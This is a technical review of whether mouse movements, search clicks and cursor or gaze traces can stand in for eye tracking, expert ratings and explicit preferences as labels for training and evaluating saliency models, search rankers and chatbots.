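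OSIE also has labels for what each region of a picture contains, so the mouse and eye data can be compared by type of content. Attention was distributed similarly in both, with a correlation of 0.94 across the labelled properties. But in the mouse data, text received less attention than in the eye data, and things that people can smell, taste, touch or operate received relatively more. Moving objects received more attention than faces in the mouse data, but less in the eye data. The two sources differed most in the background.

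How much these differences matter depends on how a developer uses the data. The mouse data would probably be fine for cropping holiday photographs around the main object. They would be a poor guide to whether drivers notice the words on a road sign, because they are a less accurate proxy for attention to text.

### Good enough for training, too poor for ranking

Tavakoli and colleagues also ran a substitution test. They trained the neural network OpenSalicon on the OSIE pictures three times, changing only the source of the attention data, and then tested each version on a separate collection of eye-tracked pictures.

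| Training data | Shuffled AUC (higher is better) | Similarity (higher is better) | KL divergence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye tracking | 0.715 | 0.390 | 1.198 |
| Mouse, crowd workers | 0.717 | 0.364 | 1.249 |
| Mouse, laboratory | 0.722 | 0.365 | 1.257 |

The three versions were statistically indistinguishable on shuffled AUC, but the version trained on eye tracking was better on the other two measures, similarity and KL divergence. To calculate similarity, researchers scale the two maps so that each adds up to 1, take the smaller value at every point and add those values. The score ranges from 0 for maps with no overlap to 1 for identical maps. KL divergence is zero for identical maps and rises steeply when a map gives little weight to places where people looked.

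The measures disagree because shuffled AUC depends only on the order of the values in a map. Suppose a picture has four equal regions, which receive 70, 20, 10 and 0 per cent of people's attention. A model that predicts 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent has the order right, so its shuffled AUC is as high as that of a perfect prediction. Its similarity is only 0.7 (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0), because it spreads attention too widely. The networks trained on mouse data similarly found the important areas but tended to overestimate them.

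The test compared the sources on the same 700 pictures, but in practice the mouse has the advantage of covering far more pictures for the same money. Kim and colleagues note that by 2017 several networks trained on SALICON's larger collection had reached the top of the standard saliency benchmarks. Tavakoli and colleagues agreed that the mouse data had been very helpful, but warned that collecting more of it might never bring models to human accuracy.

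Mouse data worked less well for testing models. Tavakoli and colleagues ranked eight saliency models by their average position on the three measures. The rankings from eye tracking and mouse tracking correlated at only 0.73 for the same pictures, while two eye-tracking rankings based on different pictures correlated at 0.95. Changing the device therefore altered the ranking more than changing the pictures did.

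This appears to contradict Jiang and colleagues, who found that mouse data "basically preserved" the order of the models and recommended it for evaluation. But they used only shuffled AUC. On that measure, Tavakoli and colleagues' published scores also rank the eight models similarly for both devices, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. Most of the disagreement comes from the other two measures. By KL divergence, for example, OpenSalicon ranked first on one device and seventh on the other.

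With only eight models, the usual approximation gives the correlation of 0.73 a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.95, and most of the disagreement comes from two models. The training data may have contributed to the disagreement. OpenSalicon had been trained on eye-tracking data in this comparison, while the developers of SalNet, another of the eight, had used SALICON's mouse data. Each model could have an advantage on test data that share the quirks of its training data.

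There is still good reason to hold test data to a higher standard than training data. A network can learn a lot from roughly correct labels, because errors on individual pictures partly cancel out and the main objects still stand out. Test labels, however, must be accurate enough to rank models that perform almost equally well. On one of the two devices, the four best models had shuffled AUC scores between 0.68 and 0.69, so a slight bias in the labels towards moving objects could easily reorder them. Such a bias is also hard to detect from the scores, because models that copy it score higher. It therefore makes sense to train on cheap mouse data and keep a smaller eye-tracked set for evaluation.

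### Which parts of a picture identify the object

In *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (2017), Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues used mouse movements to look for the features people need to recognise an object, rather than to record where people look. They built a two-player online game called Clicktionary. The teacher sees a picture and paints over parts of it with the mouse. The student starts with a blank screen, sees only the painted parts and types the name of the object. Teams do better if the student gets the answer from fewer painted patches.

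The scoring gives the teacher a reason to choose informative parts of the picture, and the student's answer tests that choice immediately. Each new patch has to touch the area of the last one, so teachers can't scatter dots to suggest an outline. If they did, the map would show that hint instead of the useful features.

Players agreed closely about what to reveal. When the researchers split them into two random groups and compared the groups' average maps, the correlation was 0.88 in one experiment and 0.79 in another. The maps did not correlate with measures of saliency, so the parts that identify an object are apparently different from those that attract the eye.

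Pairing players made the game hard to expand beyond a few hundred pictures. *Learning What and Where to Attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018) replaced the student with a neural network. In the new game, ClickMe, players saw a picture with the object's name above it and had to paint the most informative parts. The network had seven seconds to recognise the object from those parts, and players earned more points for faster answers. It succeeded about half the time. Top scorers won gift cards.

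Between February and September 2017, 1,235 ClickMe players produced 472,946 maps for 196,499 pictures. They nearly always painted the faces of animals, even snakes, and favoured the front ends and wheels of vehicles. ClickMe maps are closer to explicit labels than SALICON data is, because players knew they were picking out important parts. The game was entertaining enough that the average player painted 380 pictures.

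### Did players help people or the network?

Replacing the student with a network created a new risk. Players earned points when the network recognised the object, so they might have learned to paint whatever helped the network recognise it, even if it would not have helped a person.

The researchers included ten Clicktionary pictures in ClickMe to check for this. The maps from the two games correlated 0.59, which is about as high as could be expected, since two separate runs of Clicktionary had correlated only 0.55 on the same pictures. Maps from two ClickMe players correlated 0.58 on average when the players had painted the same picture and 0.18 when they had painted different ones. However, ten pictures are a small sample for judging nearly 200,000.

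Other evidence suggests that players did not adapt to the network. The 200 most frequent players got a correct answer from it in 53.6 per cent of rounds in both the first and second halves of their games. If they had been adapting, that rate should have risen. The average player also saw fewer pictures than the game had categories, which left little chance to learn what worked for any one kind of object.

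A further experiment tested the maps on 120 crowd workers who had never played. The researchers flashed pictures at them for 400 milliseconds with most of each picture hidden, and the workers had about half a second to decide whether it showed an animal. One group saw the parts that ranked highest in the ClickMe maps, and the other saw those that ranked highest in the SALICON maps. With ClickMe, people reached their best accuracy when only 6 per cent of the pixels were visible, but with SALICON they needed the full picture.

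This is stronger evidence than the correlation on ten pictures, because it checks the maps against what people can recognise. It also shows how much the choice of target matters, since SALICON's maps predict eye fixations well but were much less useful for finding the features people need to identify an animal. Both collections came from people moving a mouse over pictures, and the results differed because the tasks gave people reasons to do different things.

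### Training networks to use the same features

Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues then used the maps to train image classifiers. Their network had an attention module, a component that learns to strengthen the signals from some parts of a picture and weaken others. Normally the network works out for itself where to attend, guided only by whether it names the object correctly. The researchers added a second penalty for attending to different places from the players:

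total penalty = classification error + λ × distance between human map and attention map

The constant λ sets the weight given to the human maps in training. If it is zero, the maps have no effect. If it is too large, the network learns to match the maps at the expense of learning the names. At the value the researchers chose, both classification and agreement with the maps improved.

On the pictures from the game, training on the maps reduced the network's error rate from 53.9 to 49.3 per cent. It also raised the network's agreement with human maps from 64 to 89 per cent of the agreement between two players. The increase in agreement is unsurprising, since the training directly rewarded it. The drop in classification errors is more informative, because the maps do not contain the names of the objects.

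Two controls help to explain the gain. When the researchers replaced each map with a plain rectangle around the painted area, the error rate rose to 58.1 per cent, which was worse than using no maps, so the detail inside the maps was important. In the other control, they used the maps to train a standard network without the attention module. Its error rate fell only slightly, from 63.7 to 61.3 per cent, and its agreement with the human maps got worse. A valid signal can therefore be of little use if the model has no suitable way to learn from it.

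The benefit was smaller with more data. When the researchers trained on the full ImageNet collection of about 1.3 million pictures, the maps reduced the error rate from 27.3 to 26.2 per cent. Only 16 per cent of those pictures had maps, so it is unclear whether the gain shrank because the maps covered fewer pictures or because a network with plenty of ordinary labels benefits less from maps. The maps supplemented explicit labels rather than replacing them.

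Without such training, good classifiers can rely on quite different features from those people use. The Clicktionary researchers compared their maps with those of VGG16, a widely used network at the time. The correlation ranged from almost zero to 0.33, depending on how they extracted the network's map.

Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues considered it an open question whether such differences come from how networks process pictures or how developers train them. But the ClickMe maps had brought their own network's attention closer to the players' choices, and they took this as a sign that better training can help close the gap.

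## Search clicks as labels of relevance

Search engines log which results people click, and developers use the logs to train models that rank results by relevance, or how useful a result is for what the person wanted to find. The usual reference label for relevance is a judge's rating. When someone clicks the third result, the log doesn't show whether they read and rejected the first two or skipped them without reading.

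In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked students' eyes as they searched Google. They asked 34 Cornell undergraduates the same ten questions, such as where to find the tallest mountain in New York, and let them choose their own search terms. The eye tracker produced usable data for 29 of the students. Five judges who had not taken part then ranked the results on each page by how promising they looked for answering the question. The judges saw the results in random order so that Google's ranking could not influence them.

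The students mostly read from the top down. They looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first far more. They looked only about half the time at the result just below the one they clicked, and seldom at anything further down.

### What happened when the order changed

Google usually puts the best result first, so the extra clicks on it could just reflect its quality. Joachims and colleagues therefore ran a test with 22 more students, 16 of whom gave usable eye-tracking data. Six of the 16 saw Google's normal order, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw the whole page in reverse. None of the students suspected any manipulation.

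The average click landed at rank 2.66 when the results were in their normal order and at 4.03 when the order was reversed. The average would have stayed at 2.66 if the students had ignored the content of the results, and risen to about 8.3 if they had picked the same results wherever these appeared on a page of ten. It rose by roughly a quarter of that difference, partly, no doubt, because people often settle for the first acceptable result. The students also clicked less in the reversed order, 0.64 times per search instead of 0.80.

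The top two results provide a more direct comparison. In the normal order, when the judges preferred the first result, students clicked the first alone 19 times and the second alone once. When the judges preferred the second, students clicked the first alone five times and the second alone twice. In the swapped order, the counts were 15 to 1 when the judges preferred the first result and 10 to 7 when they preferred the second. The counts are small and come from a handful of students, but the difference was statistically significant in both orders.

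This tendency to click higher results regardless of their relevance is called position bias. People often miss lower results, which explains much of the bias. But the students looked at the first two results about equally often, so they must also have favoured the first for some other reason. Joachims and colleagues suggest that the students trusted Google to put the best result first.

### Why a click works better as a comparison

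Clicks are imperfect labels of relevance because they also depend on a result's position and on the quality of the other results. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (2007) measured the second effect. Judges ranked the results that students clicked at 2.10 on average in the normal order and 2.45 in the reversed order, where 1 is the best. Students clicked worse results when the top of the page was poor, so a click on such a page was weaker evidence of relevance than a click on a good page.

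The researchers got more reliable labels by comparing each clicked result with the unclicked ones above it. Suppose someone clicks the second and fourth results. This implies that the second is better than the first, and that the fourth is better than the first and the third. It implies nothing about the fifth, which the person may not have seen. Because position bias favours higher results, someone who skips one to click a lower result probably has a reason. Both results also come from the same results page, so differences in quality between results pages don't affect the comparison.

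In the first group of students, these inferred preferences matched the judges' preferences 80.8 per cent of the time. Two judges who each preferred one result to the other agreed 89.5 per cent of the time. In the second group, the inferred preferences matched the judges' 83.1 per cent of the time, and the judges agreed with each other 82.5 per cent of the time. The match rate was 88.0 per cent in the normal order, 79.6 per cent in the swapped order and 83.0 per cent in the reversed order. These differences were not statistically significant, but with so few students, a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

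Those judges saw the same short descriptions of the results as the students. When judges read the web pages instead, they agreed with the clicks 78.2 per cent of the time and with each other 86.4 per cent of the time. A small drop in agreement with the clicks is unsurprising, because people choose a result before they can read the page.

The raw agreement rate can mislead, as a different rule shows. Under this rule, a clicked result counts as better than the unclicked one just below it. This was right 84.1 per cent of the time in the first group, more often than the rule about skipped results. But someone who blindly clicked the first result every time would have scored 62.4 per cent, because Google's order was already good. When the results were shown in reverse order, the rule's accuracy fell to 70.0 per cent. The rule also only confirms the existing ranking, so it can't be used to learn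 what a search engine should change.

Searches without clicks can be informative too. About 40 per cent of searches in the second group got no clicks. If a student then reworded the search and clicked something, the researchers inferred that the clicked result was better than the top two results of the failed search. Judges who read the pages agreed with this inference 84.5 per cent of the time.

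The study covered one search engine, and its participants were young and used search engines often. The rule about skipped results also discards a lot of data, because a click on the top result produces no comparison.

### Correcting for what people saw

To use every click, later researchers modelled position bias directly. The standard model, which Luo, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Model-based Unbiased Learning to Rank*, call the examination hypothesis, holds that people click a result if they examine it and find it relevant:

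P(click) = P(examined at that position) × P(relevant)

Suppose a result at rank 1 gets clicked 18 per cent of the time, and people examine that position 90 per cent of the time. Dividing the click rate by the examination rate gives a relevance of 0.18/0.90, or 0.20. Another result, at rank 5, gets clicked 12 per cent of the time, but people examine that position only 30 per cent of the time. Its relevance is 0.12/0.30, or 0.40, twice that of the first result even though it gets fewer clicks.

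In training, developers apply the correction by weighting each click by the inverse of the propensity, which is the probability that someone examines the result. This is called inverse propensity weighting. A click at rank 1 counts as 1/0.90, or 1.11 clicks, and a click at rank 5 counts as 1/0.30, or 3.33. If the search engine shows each result 1,000 times, the 180 clicks at rank 1 count as 200 and the 120 at rank 5 count as 400. The correction for chatbot answers that users like but don't copy is similar.

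The model assumes that examination depends only on position, and that people click every relevant result they examine and nothing else. The Cornell data contradict the assumption about clicking, since position affected clicks even among results the students had looked at. The examination probabilities must also be known, and none can be zero, since no weight can recover clicks on a result that nobody saw. Users may differ in what they examine. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) proposes a correction that allows for this, but its proof still requires every relevant document to have some chance of being examined.

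Luo and colleagues derive the effect of wrong estimates of examination probability. If people examine the result at rank 5 in 30 per cent of searches but the developer assumes 20 per cent, the developer will estimate its relevance as 0.60 instead of 0.40. Even with correct estimates, low positions produce noisy data. For a relevant result with examination probability e, the variance of the weighted click is (1 − e)/e, which is 0.11 at 90 per cent, 2.3 at 30 per cent and 19 at 5 per cent. Developers often cap the weights to limit this noise, but capping brings back some of the bias.

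### Separating position from relevance

A click log doesn't record which results people examined, so developers have to estimate how likely people are to examine each rank. The simplest way is to compare click rates for the same result when it appeared at different ranks for the same search. If a result gets clicks 18 per cent of the time at rank 1 and 6 per cent at rank 5, people presumably examine rank 5 a third as often. If each result always stays at the same rank, developers can't separate examination from relevance. For example, a click rate of 12 per cent at rank 5 could come from an examination probability of 0.30 and a relevance of 0.40, or from 0.60 and 0.20.

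Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, worked out when a widely used type of click model can separate the effect of a result's position on clicks from the effect of its relevance. It is enough for some results to appear at both ranks 1 and 2, others at both 2 and 3, and so on until the chain connects all positions. Even if every result stays at one rank, the model can approximately separate the two effects as long as results with similar features appear at different ranks.

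In earlier research, models trained on clicks got worse as the search engine that collected the clicks got better. A later analysis of this pattern found that a good search engine causes no bias if the click model describes users correctly. If the model is wrong, and its errors are related to where the search engine places results, the existing ranking can amplify those errors. The experiments in this analysis used simulated clicks, so they don't show how often this happens in practice.

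### The test on Baidu's search logs

Researchers had also tested the corrections mostly on simulated clicks, which they generated from expert-rated results using a formula much like the one above. A correction that reverses the formula should do well in such a test, whether or not real people click that way.

A dataset from the Chinese search engine Baidu allowed a more realistic test. It contains more than 1.2 billion search sessions from April 2022, along with expert ratings from 0 to 4 for about 397,000 pairs of a search and a document. Its creators found that four corrections were no better overall than training on raw clicks. But *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) reported that a random ordering of the test documents scored higher than any of the creators' models, which suggested that something had gone wrong. It also reported that about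 a fifth of the documents were placeholders with no useful content.

They removed the placeholders and reran the comparison. They trained small neural networks on 1.8 million sessions, using document representations from a language model already trained on clicks. They also trained six language models from scratch. The test used expert ratings for 6,985 searches, which none of the models had seen in training. The score was DCG@10, which counts relevant documents in the top ten and gives less weight to lower positions.

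| Model and training method | Raw clicks | Inverse propensity weighting | Best other correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, one result at a time | 7.546 | 7.436 | 7.657 |
| Small network, whole list | 7.844 | 7.885 | 7.890 |
| Small network, pairs of results | 8.233 | not tested | 8.216 |
| Language model, one result at a time | 7.251 | 6.296 | 7.456 |
| Language model, whole list | 8.478 | 7.450 | 7.802 |

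Random order scored 6.693. In the small networks, the corrections changed the score by about 0.1 at most, much less than the choice of training method did. In the language models, inverse propensity weighting lowered scores substantially, and one model scored below random order. The best score in the table came from uncorrected clicks.

BM25, a formula from the 1990s that ignores clicks, scored 9.544. It counts how often the search words appear in a document, gives rare words more weight and adjusts for the document's length. Each repeat of a word adds less than the last, so at the usual settings, ten mentions in a document of average length count only about twice as much as one. The best click-trained model's score was a little over 60 per cent of the way from that of random order to that of BM25.

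Hager and colleagues also trained networks that received the BM25 score as one of their inputs. These networks could have matched BM25 by ranking on that input alone. Instead, training on clicks led them to rank worse than BM25, and the best reached only 7.810.

Position bias was clearly present in the data, since four ways of estimating it gave similar results. Correcting for it made the models better at predicting clicks but didn't bring the rankings closer to the experts' ratings.

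### Were the clicks wrong, or the test?

Clicks may be misleading in ways that correcting for position can't fix. Users could click on less relevant documents because of eye-catching pictures, neighbouring results or trust in the search engine. Hager and colleagues consider this explanation incomplete, because correcting for position has helped in simulations even where users had other biases.

Experts and users may also have judged different things. Someone who searches for "jaguar" may want a car, while an expert who sees only that word might reasonably give a page about the animal a high rating. The user may also know something from an earlier search that the expert doesn't. The judges at Cornell knew which question each student was trying to answer, which may help explain why they agreed with the clicks so often. If this difference explains the Baidu result, a ranking that scores low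 on expert ratings could still satisfy users.

There is good reason to suspect that the test was unfair to clicks, in which case neither explanation is needed. The models learned from results that Baidu had ranked in its top ten. The experts also rated documents drawn from the top 1,000 candidates, many of them presumably much less relevant. A model that has learned which of ten decent results people prefer may be poor at rejecting a document about something else. BM25 is well suited to rejecting such documents because they often lack the search terms. Also, only 12.7 per cent of the experts' searches appeared in the training data.

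A substitution test, which would train the same models on expert ratings of the same top-ten results, would have helped to separate these explanations, but Hager and colleagues didn't run one. If those models also ranked worse than BM25, the narrow range of training documents would be the likely cause. Without this test, the results are strong evidence against relying on a correction for position alone, but much weaker evidence that clicks are bad labels.

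### People who stop after one good result

Later work on the same dataset found that models trained on clicks can beat BM25. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (Yu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) reports nDCG@10, which divides DCG@10 by the best possible score for each search, so 1 is perfect. BM25 scored 0.477 and a network trained on raw clicks scored 0.495. But the network's inputs included a relevance score from another trained language model, so some of its advantage may come from that model. Because the network had these better inputs, its result doesn't directly contradict the earlier one.

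Two methods that correct only for position scored 0.493 and 0.495, which confirms that this correction alone is of little use. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the assumption that people click every relevant result they examine. In sessions with at least one click, about two-thirds of users clicked once, a third clicked twice, and only 1.2 per cent clicked more often. On a page full of good results, most of the unclicked ones are therefore relevant too, and training treats them as worse than they are.

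They found some support for this by training models on sessions with a single click, grouped by the rank of the clicked result. Clicks at rank 4 produced a better model than clicks at ranks 2 or 3, even though there were far fewer of them. The researchers suggest that a phone screen typically fits three results, so people who scroll down to the fourth have probably rejected the first three. People who click the second or third may have been happy with the first too.

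This is a problem for the Cornell rule about skipped results. One of the methods in the comparison similarly gives extra weight to pairs where the user clicked one result and probably saw the other without clicking it. It scored 0.409, far below both raw clicks and BM25. The Cornell students seem to have been rejecting the results they skipped, but a skip is weak evidence when nearly every result on the page would satisfy the user.

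Yu and colleagues' own method adds a third factor to the click formula, the probability that a search gets any click. They assume this probability is higher when the page has more good results, and give clicks from such pages less weight. Together with the correction for position, this weighting raised the score to 0.502. The gain over raw clicks is statistically significant but small.

### Clicks compared with labels from a language model

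Much of the same team then ran something close to the missing substitution test. In *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?*, Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a ranking model, one on clicks and one on relevance labels from a language model, then scored both against human ratings. They used a private Baidu dataset and a public one, TianGong-ST, from the search engine Sogou. Both sets of training labels covered results from the search logs, so the two versions learned from a similarly narrow range of documents.

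Labels from the language model produced better rankings overall, but the result depended on how common the search was. The table gives nDCG@10, using the correction that worked best for clicks.

| Searches | Baidu, clicks | Baidu, language model labels | TianGong-ST, clicks | TianGong-ST, language model labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 0.627 | 0.620 | 0.947 | 0.945 |
| Medium | 0.638 | 0.654 | 0.859 | 0.889 |
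| Rare | 0.571 | 0.621 | 0.847 | 0.853 |

For frequent searches, the advantage of clicks is tiny when measured across the top ten results, but much larger for the top result alone on TianGong-ST (0.923 against 0.833). Clicks also did better for the top result of rare searches on TianGong-ST, which is an exception to the pattern.

Yu and colleagues argue that this is because a common search returns many documents on the right subject, so the ranking depends on which are trustworthy and well made. Clicks carry some of that information, which a language model that reads only the text can miss. Rare searches get few clicks, and documents on the right subject are harder to find. Adding word-matching scores such as BM25 improved the click-trained models more than adding information about the documents themselves did, especially on rare searches. This suggests that the click-trained models were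 weak at matching the words in a search to those in a document.

They also tested whether the models could recognise irrelevant documents, and the click-trained models were worse at it. Adding irrelevant documents to their training data improved both this ability and their ranking of relevant documents. This fits the suspicion that Hager and colleagues' models performed worse than BM25 partly because their training data contained few bad results. The evidence is preliminary, though, because the researchers checked only ten irrelevant documents by hand.

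Clicks matched or beat the language model's labels on frequent searches, even though the test used human ratings. If anything, the test favoured the language model, which had received the same guidelines as the human raters. If users and experts wanted entirely different things, clicks should have done badly on every kind of search. Users and experts probably still disagree somewhat, but a shortage of clicks and of bad results explains more of the pattern.

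Clicks have also lost much of their cost advantage. The language model labelled about 2.6 million search-document pairs in 7.6 hours on eight graphics processors, which costs about $50 at the rental price the researchers quote. Its labels also have faults, since it gave the lowest rating far less often than human raters did. The best rankings combined both sources, giving more weight to clicks for frequent searches and to the language model's labels for the rest.

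## Cursor and gaze traces as ratings of chatbot answers

Chatbots produce far less click data than search engines, because many answers contain no links and people seldom click the ones that appear. Chang and colleagues therefore recorded people's cursor and eye movements as they read, to test whether these movements could predict which of two answers a reader prefers and whether training on those predictions would improve a chatbot.

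Of the 83 Mechanical Turk workers who took part, 59 remained after quality checks, which included reading each worker's summary of the conversation. The resulting dataset, IFLLM, contains 1,336 interactions, which the paper calls both tasks and questions. In 695 of them, workers compared answers from two chatbots side by side. In the other 641, they saw one answer at a time, scored it from 1 to 5 and said whether it was better than the previous one. The chatbots were chosen at random from DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B. The website logged cursor and gaze in both versions.

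### From a reading session to a predicted preference

Chang and colleagues computed more than a hundred numerical features from the logs for each pair of answers. These include how long the cursor or gaze stayed on each answer, what share of the session that was, the furthest character it reached, and the average reading position in each of 20 equal slices of the session. The researchers expected people to spend longer on an answer they liked and to read more of it.

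They fed these features, along with the lengths of the question and the answers, to a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees. Each tree makes a prediction from a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the cursor spent more than ten seconds on the left answer. The forest averages their predictions, so it gives a probability as well as a choice.

The researchers split the 695 side-by-side pairs into five parts and tested the models on each part after training on the other four. Models that saw only the text did little better than guessing. ModernBERT, a small language model trained on the pairs, predicted 55.5 per cent of the workers' choices, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted 53.0 per cent without training on them. The forest reached 60.9 per cent with gaze features, 62.7 per cent with cursor features and 64.2 per cent with both. Using both predicted only about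 ten more pairs correctly than using cursor features alone, which is weak evidence that gaze adds anything.

### How much of the gain is real

The 64.2 per cent figure is probably too high because the researchers used the test pairs to choose the features. Before the five-part test, they trained a forest on all 695 pairs and kept the 50 features it relied on most. With so many candidates, some features will match the workers' choices by luck, and selecting them on the test pairs makes them appear predictive. A forest that used all the features avoided this problem and scored 60.7 per cent. Dropping useless features can also bring a real improvement, so the true figure may lie in between, but the safer estimate of the gain over text is about five percentage points instead of nine.

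The test may also have been too easy, because just 27 people did 80 per cent of the tasks and Chang and colleagues don't mention keeping each worker's pairs together in one part of the data. The forest could therefore have been fitted to the habits of a few frequent workers, and it might do worse on new ones. Adding the identities of the five most active workers as an input did not improve its predictions, which is mildly reassuring, but a distinctive way of moving the mouse might already identify a worker.

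Answer length is another possible explanation. The forest gave the length features little weight, which suggests that it wasn't just picking the longer answer. But when someone reads to the end, the furthest character reached equals the answer's length, so that feature also measures length. The published comparison doesn't include a forest trained on length alone, which would show how much this matters.

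The workers also knew they would have to choose a preferred answer. Some features exclude periods when a worker was probably marking a preference or typing, but others cover the whole session, so the cursor's path to the preference buttons might reveal part of the choice. Ordinary users have no such buttons, so their cursor data would lack this signal.

The results are less encouraging when workers see one answer at a time, as in most chatbots. The forest correctly predicted whether a worker preferred the current answer to the previous one 62.9 per cent of the time, compared with 52.4 per cent for ModernBERT. This test used only 248 examples, because 70 per cent of the workers' choices favoured the current answer and the researchers discarded some to balance the two sides. The forest's predictions of the score from 1 to 5 explained only about 5 per cent of the variation. Chang and colleagues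 point out that some workers score more generously than others, and that workers rarely changed their score within a session.

### When the cursor follows the eyes

Cursor features can only reflect reading if the cursor's position is related to where people look. In IFLLM, cursor and gaze positions were strongly correlated for medium and long answers, where workers had to keep the cursor over the text to scroll, but only weakly for short ones. The forest also relied more on gaze when answers were short. Much of the cursor signal therefore seems to come from the design of the text box.

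Without such a box, people use the cursor in different ways. *An Exploration of Cursor tracking Data* (2015) lists three that earlier researchers saw on search pages: moving the cursor along each line while reading, moving it down the page, and leaving it next to an interesting result. A cursor that stays still for ten seconds could therefore mark an interesting result, or the person could be reading something else.

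The cursor can be far from where a person is looking. Latifzadeh, Gwizdka and Leiva (2025), in *A Versatile Dataset of Mouse and Eye Movements*, recorded 47 people on 2,776 pages of Google results with a laboratory eye tracker. On a screen 1,280 pixels wide, the cursor was on average 373 pixels from their gaze, about twice the distance in an earlier study. The gap was larger vertically than horizontally, which makes it harder to tell from the cursor which line or result a person is reading.

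Scrolling and other actions can make up for some of this. In *Getting the Most from Eye-Tracking*, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2023) estimated how long people spent on each item in a university newsletter, using nine eye-tracking sessions to measure the true reading times. When they assumed that people were reading the item nearest the cursor, the average error was 46 per cent on items read for at least ten seconds. Ignoring the cursor and dividing the time according to how much of the window each item filled gave an error of 43 per cent. A neural network that combined cursor position, scrolling, clicks and the position of each item cut the error to 27 per cent, even on people who weren't in its training data. Browser logs can therefore give a rough idea of what people read, but cursor position alone is a poor guide.

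Researchers can make the cursor follow the reader's gaze by blurring all the text except the part around the cursor, as in the earlier research on pictures. *Modeling Bottom-up Information Quality during Language Processing* (2025) describes this method, called Mouse Tracking for Reading, and cites earlier evidence that its reading times correlate strongly with those from eye trackers. Few people would tolerate a chatbot that blurred its answers, though, so this correlation is little evidence that ordinary cursor logs track gaze.

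Chang and colleagues did not test how much the cursor signal depends on their layout. Researchers could test this by showing the same answers in boxes tall enough to need no scrolling and measuring how much the forest's accuracy falls. If the accuracy depends on the scrolling box, the method would be of little use in a chat window that scrolls as a whole. It would also be of little use on a phone, which has no cursor.

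### A more accurate reward model, a worse chatbot

Chang and colleagues next used the predictions to train eight small language models with between 1 and 4 billion parameters. They first trained all eight to imitate the chatbots' answers, then used direct preference optimisation to make each model favour the answers that a reward model had picked. GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, scored the answers the models gave to 300 questions from the single-answer tasks before and after this second step, on a scale of 1 to 10.

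| Source of the preferences | Agreement with workers | Gain in quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' own choices | 100% by definition | 0.11 |
| Language model, text only | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| Language model, text and behaviour | 59.0% | 0.20 |
| Random forest, gaze | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| Random forest, cursor | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| Random forest, cursor and gaze | 64.2% | 0.19 |

The most accurate reward model did not train the best chatbots. Adding gaze to the cursor features increased agreement with the workers but cut the gain in chatbot quality by almost half. The gaze forest predicted choices better than the text-only model but was no better for training chatbots. The paper's abstract reports the highest accuracy and the largest improvement, which came from different models. The forest with cursor and gaze reached the 64 per cent accuracy, while the claim that behaviour "nearly triples" the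 improvement is based on the forest with the cursor alone.

Chang and colleagues suggest that the forest with both signals overfitted by learning noise in the gaze data. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) gives a reason to expect such noise, since webcams are usually too slow and imprecise to follow the eyes during reading. The results by answer length also fit this explanation. Adding gaze data to the cursor forest lowered the gain from 0.22 to 0.20 on short answers and from 0.43 to 0.23 on long ones.

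But overfitting normally lowers accuracy on test data, and here accuracy rose. How the researchers chose the features could explain this. If some of the chosen gaze features matched the test pairs by luck, they would raise the measured accuracy without making the preferences any better for training. The difference in quality could also be partly luck, since it is only about twice its standard error. The cursor forest's advantage over the text-only model is more convincing because it is about three times its standard error.

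The poor result for the workers' own choices is harder to explain. The cursor forest's predictions differed from the workers' choices on about 260 of the 695 pairs, yet chatbots trained on those predictions did better than chatbots trained on the workers' choices. Chang and colleagues point to a difference in training. The reward models gave a probability for each choice, so the researchers could use a version of the training method that puts more weight on confident predictions. The workers had only said which answer they preferred, so the researchers used the standard version. Because both the labels and the training method changed, the experiment does not show that cursor movements are better training labels than explicit preferences.

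Confidence can't be the whole explanation, since the text-only model also gave probabilities and did no better than the workers. The forest may also have smoothed out careless choices by learning what usually goes with a preference, or GPT-4.1 mini and the workers may have valued different things. The researchers could separate these effects by training on the workers' choices, weighted by the forest's confidence in them.

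The judge's scores were also noisy for individual models. Before preference training, OLMo 2 1B scored 4.23 in the comparison with the cursor forest but 4.62 in the comparison with the workers' choices, although it should have been the same model answering the same questions. This noise mostly cancelled out over the eight models, whose average starting score was between 4.84 and 4.89 in every comparison. The cursor forest improved all eight models, but the text-only preferences produced larger gains for two of them.

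### A small check with human judges

Because a language model did the main scoring, Chang and colleagues also paid Mechanical Turk workers to judge some of the answers, but only for 30 questions and one model, Llama 3.2 3B. Two workers checked each answer's facts online before rating it. The researchers used these ratings to compare the forest that used cursor and gaze with the text-only model. The workers did not rate answers from the model trained with the cursor-only forest, which had produced the largest gain.

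The workers scored answers from the model trained with the forest 0.38 points higher overall than answers from before the preference training. They found them more relevant but slightly less informative. For the text-only model, one table gives a change of −0.41 and another gives −0.05. The second table also lists −0.41 as the result for a different question, so the −0.41 in the first table is probably a copying error. If −0.05 is correct, the forest still has an advantage, but a smaller one.

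Two workers' overall scores correlated at only 0.25 for the forest and 0.35 for the text-only model. This low agreement weakens Chang and colleagues' argument for using GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, which is that it agreed with a worker about as well as another worker did. On the full 300 questions, GPT-4.1 mini also gave the text-only version of Llama 3.2 3B the larger gain, 0.54 compared with 0.38, the opposite of the workers' preference on the first 30.

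### Longer reading can mean the opposite

In IFLLM, more time on an answer usually meant that the worker liked it, but laboratory data appear to show the reverse. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) tracked the eyes of 24 people as they read pairs of chatbot answers, one answer at a time. The 360 questions and their answers came from OASST1, a public collection of rated conversations. People spent more time per word on the answers rated worse in that collection.

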